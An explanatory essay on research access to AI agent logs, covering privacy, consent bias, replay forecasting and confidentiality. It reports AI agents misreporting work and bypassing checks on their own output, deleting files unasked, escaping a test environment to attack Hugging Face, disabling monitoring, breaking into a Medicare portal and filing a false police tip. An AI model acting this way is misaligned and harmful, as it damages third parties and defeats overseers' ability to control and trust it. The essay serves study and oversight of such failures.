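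*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, tested whether this works on many people at once. Given two collections of text without names, their system had to find the people who appeared in both. A model extracted identifying details from each person's writing. The system then searched for similar profiles, and a model compared the best candidates and decided whether any matched. In the most successful setting, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. The best method without language models found almost none of the true matches at that precision.

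These figures come from conditions that favored identification. To check the answers, Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identities they already knew. Some had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn, and people who do that may be less guarded than most. In other tests, the system had to match two parts of the same person's Reddit history, but a user who appears in only one collection has no match to find.

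None of these experiments used agent logs, so their rates don't apply directly to such logs. A short coding session may contain little biographical detail, but a single session with an assistant that has access to an inbox could record more identifying detail than many people post on a forum in a year.

### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The largest dispute over outside access to AI logs arose in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the court later combined its case with those of other publishers. One question was how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles in real use, which has to be measured from logs.

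The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and eventually agreed to 20 million. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and chats from Enterprise customers, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

The two sides then disagreed about whether the publishers could see the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. On November 10, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million in de-identified form. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the existing protections were inadequate. She also cited another copyright case in which a court had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records.

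OpenAI (2025) objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the court in that case never had to consider users' privacy. It also argued that nearly all of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant. The publishers themselves estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% were likely to be useful, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations. The rest could include letters to partners and questions about immigration status or personal finances, written by people unconnected to the lawsuit. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed in December, cites a well-known law review article by Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymization.

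OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but it would have been a poor way to measure a rate. The publishers would have received only what OpenAI's search terms found, and they couldn't have checked what the search missed. Researchers face the same problem if they try to measure a detector's sensitivity without access to the sessions it didn't flag.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He relied on the smaller sample, the de-identification, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with confidential material. OpenAI had compared the order to disclosing wiretapped phone calls. Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had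 voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business, and this reasoning applies whether or not the conversations are anonymous.

In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI adds that it designed its access controls to stop the publishers from copying or printing irrelevant data. According to the publishers' brief asking the court to penalize OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026), an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions in the first version OpenAI produced, or roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22, about a week before the end of fact-finding. The redactions in that version still covered some of the publishers' names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles.

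Redaction could easily ruin agent logs for research. If a tool removed the folder name from `rm -r data/customer_exports_2025`, a researcher would see that the agent had deleted something, but not whether it was customer data or temporary files.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The two sides were to discuss the privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026). The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had already de-identified 78 million conversations by June 2023, well before it spent months preparing the sample of 20 million. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting more than a million conversations selected for that sample and substituting others,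 which could have made the sample less representative.

OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

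The order applies only to the parties in the lawsuit, so it gives researchers no right of access. But it shows that a US court was willing to let outsiders with a strong enough reason read a very large number of private logs under restrictions.

### Does privacy rule out outside readers?

The argument against outside access goes roughly like this:

1. Agent logs contain personal data.
2. Removing names doesn't reliably make them anonymous.
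3. Users entrusted this data to the AI company, so only the company may read it.
4. No safeguard can make it acceptable for anyone else to do so.
5. Outside researchers therefore may not read agent logs.

The evidence for the claims about personal data and anonymity is strong, but these claims do little to settle whether researchers can have access, because the GDPR regulates the use of personal data without prohibiting it. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the EDPB has separate draft guidelines on using personal data for scientific research. Researcher access therefore depends on whether only the company may read the logs, and on whether safeguards could allow researchers to read them too.

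In practice, the logs have readers beyond the company's own staff. Automated systems scan them for misuse, and OpenAI had a language model grade users' conversations for its study of misbehavior in ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action whose plaintiffs allege that workers at outside firms read millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, a claim the court has yet to test. In another privacy case, OpenAI argued that it expressly tells users in its terms that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A company that relies on such terms can't also claim that nobody else may ever see the logs.

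Defenders of the argument can reply that a contractor follows the company's instructions, and that under the GDPR the company remains responsible for what happens to the data. But an independent researcher chooses the question and the method, and so needs a separate legal justification. This difference affects who is accountable more than how much privacy the user loses. It also means that outsiders get access most easily when the company decides what they study, which is unfortunate for research.

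They can also reply that automated scanning is harmless because no person learns anything from it. This is partly right, although people may then read whatever the software flags. Scanning could also help limit outside access. The company could run a detector on all the logs internally and let researchers read only the flagged sessions and a sample of the others. This would expose far fewer people than handing over all the logs.

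Every additional reader still adds some risk that logs will leak or that the reader will recognize someone they know. Medical research has the same problem, but it still allows outsiders access. In the United States, a review board can let researchers use identifiable health records without each patient's permission if the privacy risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impractical. Some institutions also require researchers to work in secure rooms or on locked-down computers, where they can analyze records but can't take copies. An AI company could make similar arrangements for agent logs, after automatically removing passwords and access keys.

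Unlike a medical record, which is mainly about one patient, a single agent session can contain private information about dozens of people. Doctors have legal and professional duties of confidentiality, while an AI researcher's duties may come only from a contract. Legislators could add legal duties for researchers. The United Kingdom, for example, has made it a crime, with some exceptions, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of the organization responsible for the data.

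Privacy is therefore a good reason not to publish raw agent logs or hand them over in bulk, but a much weaker reason to stop a few vetted researchers from reading several thousand sessions under supervision. The hardest objection is that the developer can agree to share the session but can't agree on behalf of someone like the violinist, and a researcher who wanted to ask her would first have to find out who she is.

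## Consent and the logs that users give

Permission and privacy are separate requirements. Suppose a contract lets an AI company use a customer's logs only to provide the service. If the company counts how many of those sessions ended in an error, it breaks the contract, even though the count exposes nobody. Conversely, a developer could freely choose to publish a session about a failing import test, and expose a violinist whose complaint appears in the log.

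Researchers who rely on consent get logs only from people who agreed to share them. These people may use agents for different work than other users do, or supervise the agents more closely. The agents' failure rate in these logs may therefore differ from the rate among other users, however many sessions these people share.

### Who can agree to release a session

Several parties have a stake in the invented session. The developer typed the request and may not want colleagues to read it. The employer owns the code and is responsible for the customer exports, and the customers wrote the orders and complaints that the agent read.

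AI companies generally ask only the account holder for consent to share a session. On a business plan this is the employer, who can agree even if the developer objects. On a personal plan it is the developer, who may have no authority over the code. Anthropic's *Data policies* apply one data-sharing setting to everything a person does on its Free, Pro and Max plans, including work in Claude Code. A developer who uses a personal Max plan at work can therefore share an employer's code by leaving that setting on.

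Nobody asks the customers for their consent. A researcher could avoid the problem by accepting only sessions whose contents were already public, but that would exclude most office work. Without that restriction, the researcher needs a legal basis other than consent. The GDPR offers several, including a legitimate interest that the rights of the people concerned don't override.

Consent is hard to take back once a log is public. A user who changes their mind can ask the publisher to delete a session, but other people may already have downloaded it. If researchers can read logs only on the log holder's computers, the holder can still remove a session.

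### What current terms allow

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained models on consumer users' data only if they had switched on a setting that allowed it. Now it may do so unless they switch the setting off. Wheeler (2025) reported the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms. The GDPR doesn't count silence or a pre-ticked box as consent, so a company with this kind of default needs another legal ground for training on European users' data.

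Some sessions remain available even when users switch the setting off. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may still analyze conversations flagged for safety review and may train its safety team's models on them. The policy tracker ConductAtlas quotes a clause from Anthropic's privacy policy that also lets the company use them to "advance AI safety research". The available sessions from people who refused are therefore mostly suspicious ones. A researcher who simply added them to ordinary sessions from willing users would overstate the failure rate.

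Anthropic doesn't train generative models on the code and prompts that business customers send to Claude Code unless they choose to provide this data, for example through its Development Partner Program. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy doesn't cover data that the company processes on a commercial customer's behalf, according to ConductAtlas, so a researcher would have to look at that customer's contract.

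Letting a company use logs to improve its models is different from letting outsiders study them. A user might be glad to help academics count failures but unwilling to help build a commercial product, or the other way round, and a single setting can't record both choices. Companies have nevertheless used permission for model improvement as a condition for research. When Anthropic analyzed Claude Code sessions for outside researchers in 2026, it sampled only consumer users who had given that permission and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. OpenAI applied a similar condition to the ChatGPT conversations in its own study of misbehavior.

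Businesses are the customers most likely to connect agents to payroll systems or patient records. The sessions in which an agent could do the most damage are therefore among those that researchers are least likely to get through user consent.

### How consent changes the failure rate

Suppose people run a million agent sessions in a month, 40% of them for hobby projects and 60% for work. Agents fail in 0.1% of hobby sessions and 0.6% of work sessions, perhaps because work systems are more complicated. Hobbyists are much more willing to share their logs.

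| | Shared | Not shared | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby sessions | 160,000 | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| Failures in hobby sessions | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Work sessions | 40,000 | 560,000 | 600,000 |
| Failures in work sessions | 240 | 3,360 | 3,600 |
| Overall failure rate | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.40% |

A researcher with all the shared logs would find 400 failures in 200,000 sessions and report a rate of 0.2%, half the true rate. If the sessions are independent, the margin of error would be about 0.02 percentage points. That margin accounts for chance but not for differences between users who share their logs and users who don't. Collecting more shared logs would narrow the margin without correcting this bias.

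The researcher can correct this if the company publishes the mix of hobby and work sessions. Weighting the two rates by their true shares gives 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 0.6%, which is the correct 0.4%. The correction works only if agents fail equally often in shared and unshared sessions of the same kind. Suppose businesses withhold their logs precisely when an agent works on live systems, and agents fail in 1.2% of those sessions. The true overall rate would then be 0.74%, but the shared logs would look the same and the corrected estimate would still be 0.4%.

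Without any assumption about the unshared sessions, the 200,000 shared ones establish only that the overall failure rate is between 0.04%, if none of the unshared sessions failed, and 80.04%, if all of them did. Anyone who reports a narrower range is assuming something about the users who refused to share, and should state that assumption.

A change in the default can also be mistaken for a change in the agents. When Anthropic changed its default in September 2025, it probably gained usable sessions from many people who would never have bothered to opt in. If these users gave agents easier tasks, the measured failure rate would fall even if the agents stayed the same.

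### WildChat: free access in exchange for the log

The best-known open collection of chat logs, described in *WildChat* (2024), came from people who got free access to chatbots in exchange for their conversations. Its creators put two chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, and recorded what people typed. Users didn't need an account, but they first saw an agreement covering the collection, use and sharing of their data. The first public version has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

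*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that users had to consent twice, which is clearer permission than a default setting provides. Privacy remained a concern even with this consent, because other researchers later alerted the dataset's creators to personal details they had not removed before release.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that WildChat's free access without a login may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model's limits. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that this arrangement may encourage sensitive or disallowed uses. Heavy users are also more prominent in WildChat than in a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

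It is hard to tell how many people WildChat contains, because it identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. One person may have several addresses, and several people may share one. This also makes it hard to calculate a realistic margin of error by resampling whole users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses after cleaning a later version, treats its results about individual users with caution. The later data also contain huge spikes in daily conversations. Most of this activity seems not to be real conversation, and the paper avoids most of it by using only conversations from before September 2024.

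### SWE-chat and other coding logs from public projects

WildChat contains almost no agent work. The closest equivalent for coding agents is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected sessions from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves an agent's log alongside the code the agent helped to write. The developers had opted in to this logging and pushed the logs to public projects on GitHub, mainly to keep a searchable history of their own work. The researchers found the logs through a search.

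*SWE-chat* had about 6,000 sessions in its first release in April 2026. By September it had almost 18,000, from 707 projects, with about two million tool calls. Baumann and colleagues used automatic tools to remove names, contact details and passwords, and included only projects whose licenses allow redistribution.

Most sessions look successful. A language model rated each one from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. People gave similar scores to a sample of 100 sessions. The researchers also read the 50 lowest-rated sessions. Most often, either the user had stopped the agent before it delivered anything useful, or the agent had done work unrelated to the request.

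The other measures are less flattering:

- Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the saved project.
- Users interrupted Claude Code or objected to its output after about half of their prompts.
- When agents wrote nearly all the code, a security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all.

These figures come from an unusual group of developers, all early adopters of a new tool who were working on public code. About 16% of the sessions come from the project of Entire, the company that makes the tool. As the collection grew between its two releases, the share of agents' code that survived rose from 44% to 59%, while the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from a change in the mix of agents and contributors.

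The worst bias comes from how Entire saves logs. A session becomes public only when the developer saves some of the resulting work to the project. If they throw everything away, the log never appears, although these sessions would be the most useful for studying failure. Nobody knows what share of sessions are abandoned, but Baumann and colleagues estimate how much they could matter. The average success score in the collection is 73. If 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 59.

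Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, used SWE-chat to estimate how often two specific failures occur. Its *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) found severe "overselling", such as claiming that tests passed when the agent never ran them, in 1.8% of sessions. The agent seriously weakened or bypassed a check on its own work in 1.9% of sessions. One developer's sessions accounted for almost half of these severe bypasses. Leaving out that developer's sessions would reduce the rate to about 1%, unless they made up a large share of the total. One person can affect a volunteer sample this much because nothing limits how many sessions each volunteer gives.

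*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 sessions saved by SpecStory, a tool that stores chat histories as text files, which some developers had uploaded to public projects. The researchers used a language model to find cases in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended, and the developer objected. They found 16,118 cases, and human checks suggested that about 93% were genuine. In 90.5% of the cases, the harm was extra effort or lost trust rather than irreversible damage.

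This method can't count failures that the user didn't notice. In the invented session, the agent didn't mention deleting the customer exports, so the developer had no reason to complain and the session would count as free of failures. The true share of cases involving irreversible damage could be higher than the study's estimate if agents often leave such damage out of their reports.

The mix of failures also depends on which tool supplied the logs. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 49% of the cases from command-line sessions, compared with 32% of those from code-editor sessions. SWE-chat contains only command-line sessions, while most of the SpecStory sessions come from editors, so changing the proportions of the two sources would change the overall result.

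The GitHub collection described earlier avoids some of these biases by not asking for consent. Richards and colleagues argue that SWE-chat's opt-in method favors successful sessions, whereas their own collection also includes failed ones. They took the logs from an undocumented GitHub interface and point out that GitHub's rules allow people to collect public data by any method. Probably few of the developers expected this use when they assigned work to an agent. Collecting logs that are already public probably does little extra harm, but researchers get a fuller sample because they don't depend on each person's agreement.

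### Donating agent logs

Developers can also donate logs directly, and several new schemes make this easy. *DataClaw* removes passwords and personal details from a user's coding sessions and publishes the sessions with one command. Its makers call it a "performance art project" and present it as a protest against AI companies that built their models on public information and now restrict the use of their own data. Trace Commons makes a similar appeal in *An open commons for code agent traces*. Such campaigns probably attract developers with strong views about open data, whose work may not resemble the work done at a bank.

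Trace Commons has the more careful process. Its software cleans the log on the donor's machine, shows what it removed, and sends nothing until the donor confirms. A maintainer then reviews the donation before it becomes public. The scheme accepts only work on public, openly licensed projects, which largely solves the problem of the employer's permission but also excludes the private systems that researchers know least about.

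Hugging Face's *Agent Traces*, a guide to uploading sessions to the company's platform, warns that the sessions can include screenshots, private code and personal data. Checking for these takes effort, and a donor who has to review hundreds of tool calls may well give only short or tidy sessions. The donor can also leave out embarrassing sessions, such as one in which an agent deleted customer data because nobody had restricted its permissions.

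*ACT 2.5B*, a newer collection, has 26,999 coding sessions from developers who signed an authorization that expressly allows public release. So far its creators have published only a preview. They drew 200 sessions for it and withheld 17, 15 of them after checking the images inside the logs. Withholding the same share of the full collection would remove about 2,300 sessions. Many of these would presumably contain screenshots, so agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen could be underrepresented.

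All these collections are tiny compared with real use. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, covers a sample of 13 million sessions from 3.2 million GitHub Copilot users in June 2026 alone. SWE-chat's 18,000 sessions are about 0.14% of that. A random sample of 18,000 sessions would be plenty for measuring fairly common failures, but these sessions weren't randomly sampled, so researchers need some way to check how far the results are from the real rates.

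### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested a method, called deployment simulation, for predicting a new model's real failure rates from existing logs. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for known kinds of misbehavior. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain a false claim about using a tool, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After the new model's release, the researchers grade its real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

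The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. When the real rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time across all the tracked kinds of misbehavior, including deceptive ones. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as hate or harassment. Of the 13 large changes in that category, the simulation predicted 12 correctly (92%) and the usual test predicted seven. With so few cases, the simulation's true success rate for disallowed content could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

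OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were around tenfold or worse. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

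Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues found this by having GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment, a test in which the forecast should have matched the real rate. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

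For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well as the simulation. The researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would do better. It did for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior but not on average, so the results didn't support the prediction. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed a lot. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a company can't rely on the simulation only in those cases.

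According to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For example, the company says a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Agents' most serious failures may be at least this rare.

### How well WildChat predicts real rates

Outsiders can replay WildChat conversations, though not OpenAI's private ones. Sheahan and Carroll tested this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and five OpenAI models. For each model, they used the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in the new replies to forecast the rates in real ChatGPT use. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate.

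Williams and colleagues report average errors for three of the same models. The table shows both results applied to a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies.

| Conversations replayed | Size of error | Range for the real rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic, average error | 1.75 times | 6 to 18 |
| WildChat, average error | 2.44 times | 4 to 24 |
| WildChat, 95% of forecasts | 11 times | 0.9 to 110 |

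Forecasts based on WildChat are surprisingly good, given that its conversations were two or three years old. An outside researcher could use them to distinguish a failure that happens in one reply in 100 from one that happens in one in 100,000, but couldn't reliably tell whether a new model had halved a failure rate, because the forecasts are often wrong by more than a factor of two. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

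Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to recognize some kinds of deception. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, removing the reasoning raised the average error of forecasts for these kinds only from 3.6 to 4.0 times. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a confident-sounding reply doesn't show whether the model had doubts.

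The comparison shows less about true failure rates than it seems to. OpenAI used the same grading method for the replayed conversations and the real ones. If the grader missed half of all failures in both, the forecast would match the measured rate perfectly, but both would be half the true rate. The test also compared two groups of people who had all given permission, and neither group included business customers.

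### From chat to agents

The forecasts were worst for the behavior most relevant to agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehavior connected with tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. The errors for these were on average about 37 times larger than for the other 13 kinds. A few enormous misses probably account for that average, because these six are nearly a third of the 19 kinds, yet 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. A researcher still wouldn't know in advance which forecasts would miss.

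These six rates came from ChatGPT rather than Codex. Most WildChat conversations are short, and about two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages. The dataset has few situations in which an agent could delete the wrong folder after 50 tool calls. The factor of 11 is therefore not a reasonable margin of error for a coding agent's failure rate.

Replaying an agent session is also harder than replaying a chat. When the new model runs a command, something has to return a result, but letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the very damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model play the part of the tools. They gave it:

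- the original session, so that it could return the same result when the agent repeated a command;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could safely run some commands;
- a database of real tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff. A separate model saw pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the four aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehavior were close to those in real use.

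This is good evidence that simulated tools can be realistic, but weaker evidence that the method predicts a new agent's failures. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but didn't report how often it failed once staff were using it. The simulation covers only the agent's next turn, although that turn can contain many tool calls. It would miss failures that could develop when an agent makes a small mistake early and builds on it over several later requests.

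Outside researchers could try something similar with SWE-chat. Its logs are linked to saved versions of public code, so they could often restore a project roughly as it was and let a new agent continue from there. They would not have OpenAI's database of tool results or any files the developer hadn't saved to the project. More importantly, they would have no real failure rate to compare with their forecast.

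Only the companies can make that comparison. OpenAI or Anthropic could replay SWE-chat sessions with one of its models, measure the same failures in its own coding traffic, and publish both sets of rates without releasing any private logs. Sheahan and Carroll call for this kind of check on open collections of agent logs. Ideally, the company would report the rates from its own traffic separately for consumers and businesses, since SWE-chat might predict one much better than the other.

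## Commercial confidentiality: what companies protect and which reasons hold

An AI company that had counted its agents' failures could publish the failure rates without showing its logs to outsiders. It could report, for example, that last quarter its coding agent deleted files nobody had asked it to delete in 0.02% of business sessions. OpenAI has published rates like this for ChatGPT, but it left out business customers. A company can give confidentiality as one reason for leaving them out.

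"Confidential" can refer to a customer's secrets, the developer's own methods, the model's written reasoning, security details, or facts that would hurt the company in court or in the press. A company can withhold the raw logs, examples of failures, the method it used to count failures, or the failure rate, and a good reason to withhold the logs may not justify withholding the rate.

### Customers' secrets and contracts

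Suppose a bank's agent is drafting papers for an unannounced takeover. Anyone who read the log could trade on the news, and the AI company can fairly object that the secret isn't its to share. The bank also has a legal reason to restrict access, because in the United States and the EU a trade secret is protected only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

This justifies keeping raw logs from anyone who hasn't accepted strict duties of secrecy, and publishing an example only if the customer agrees or somebody has rewritten it beyond recognition. But the figure of 0.02% reveals nothing about the takeover. A rate for a very small group, however, can reveal one customer's results. If only one bank uses the agent for takeovers, the failure rate for "takeover work" is that bank's failure rate. The company can avoid this by reporting only on groups that have many customers and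 in which no single customer accounts for most of the sessions.

Customer contracts are a bigger obstacle to publishing a failure rate than the secrets themselves, because some forbid even counting failures. The company could add a clause to its standard terms that lets it count failures and publish the totals, and the clause would take effect as customers renewed. Large banks and hospitals would probably have enough bargaining power to remove it, so the rate might omit some of the riskiest uses. The company should at least publish the share of business sessions that the rate covers.

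### Methods, reasoning and security

A log can show how a developer built its agent, including the standing instructions, the tool design and how the software divides a long job among several models. A rival might copy in a week what took months of trial and error. This concern is most serious for internal deployment, where logs may also describe unreleased models. It is weaker for customers' sessions. Claude Code, for example, leaves a readable transcript on the user's machine, so any rival with a subscription can study transcripts of its own sessions.

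A failure rate such as 0.02% wouldn't help anyone build a better agent. Readers also need to know how the company defined a failure, how it chose the sessions, and how many failures its detector misses, but they don't need the detector's code.

The total number of sessions is slightly more sensitive, because it shows rivals how much business the company has. Even if the company leaves the total out, anyone can estimate it from the failure rate and the margin of error. The company can instead measure the rate in a random sample of a million sessions. It would expect about 200 failures, giving a margin of error of roughly 14% of the rate either way, and rivals would learn only the size of the sample.

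A model's written reasoning is valuable because rivals can use it as training data. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, which developers call distillation, is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt the reasoning even in logs kept on customers' machines. Tool calls pose a similar but milder risk, since a large record of successful work could help train another company's agent.

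The danger is mostly that a rival could train on logs copied in bulk. This justifies keeping the logs on the company's computers, but a researcher who reads 2,000 sessions there and leaves with notes has little that a rival could use for training. Hiding the agent's reasoning from such researchers also makes some failures, such as concealed uncertainty, much harder to measure.

An incident in Australia illustrates the case for keeping security details secret. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The log presumably contained working instructions for breaking in. Security researchers normally tell a system's owner about a weakness first and publish the details after the owner has had time to fix it. The same practice would suit examples of agent failures. A company can also reasonably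 keep the workings of its detectors secret for longer, because attackers could use that knowledge to avoid detection.

A failure rate is much less useful to an attacker. Someone who learned that agents obey instructions hidden in web pages in 2% of sessions still wouldn't know which instructions work, and could find out more by experimenting. The detector's sensitivity is riskier to publish, because attackers could learn from a low figure that monitoring is weak. The company could publish a failure rate corrected for missed failures, and give the sensitivity only to whoever checks the calculation.

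### Liability and reputation

In a lawsuit, by contrast, the rate may be the most damaging information the company could release. If customers ran 50 million sessions last quarter, a rate of 0.02% means the agent deleted something without being asked in 10,000 of them. A customer who had lost data could use the figure to argue that the company knew about the problem and kept selling the agent, and a rival could use it in an advertisement.

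A company's best argument for secrecy is that publishing failures could hurt the more careful firm. Suppose two companies' agents each fail in 100 of a million sessions, but one company detects 90 of its failures and the other detects 10. If both publish what they found, the more careful company appears to have nine times as many failures, and it has also created more evidence for opposing lawyers to use against it.

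This is a good argument for correcting the rates and for having all companies publish on the same date with the same definitions. It is a weak reason to publish nothing, because customers need the rate to decide whether to give an agent access to their files. Drug makers can't keep side effects secret just because sales would fall. An agreement that lets a company redact "confidential" material from an outside evaluator's report should therefore specify which interests justify a redaction. Otherwise the company could use the clause to remove embarrassing percentages as well as customers' passwords.

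### The California lawsuit

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, published a technical report in August, and asked METR to investigate independently. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. A coalition of 15 states had separately demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

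California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of the "full universe of incidents" and answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

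OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and notified the affected organizations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also objects that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

California's case against OpenAI could lead a cautious lawyer to advise either less disclosure or more. Some of the material in the case comes from OpenAI's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions the company's report that internal agents could disable monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI had published less, the state would have had less to quote. But OpenAI also gave the state an argument by disclosing only about a third of the known incidents.

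OpenAI could never realistically have stayed silent about the main attack, because Hugging Face knew about it. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Companies have a much stronger incentive to stay silent when no outsider has noticed anything.

The possible penalty, like a failure rate, depends on what is counted. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. A company deciding whether to publish a failure rate would find it very hard to estimate what the decision might cost.

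### Failing to look and failing to disclose

An incident can stay private because the company knows and keeps quiet, or because it hasn't looked. The Medicare breach involved both kinds of delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from emails and text messages released in Australia's parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
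| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 at most |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Checking what the agent had done would justify some of the second delay, but keeping the weakness secret from attackers would not, because Services Australia couldn't fix the portal until it knew about the problem. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His own government was also slow, taking nine days to get the news from Services Australia's inbox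 to his office.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent read patient-level records. This is reassuring, but the company was reviewing its own log.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) doesn't give the date on which Anthropic discovered the tip, so its readers can't tell how much of Anthropic's delay came from failing to look.

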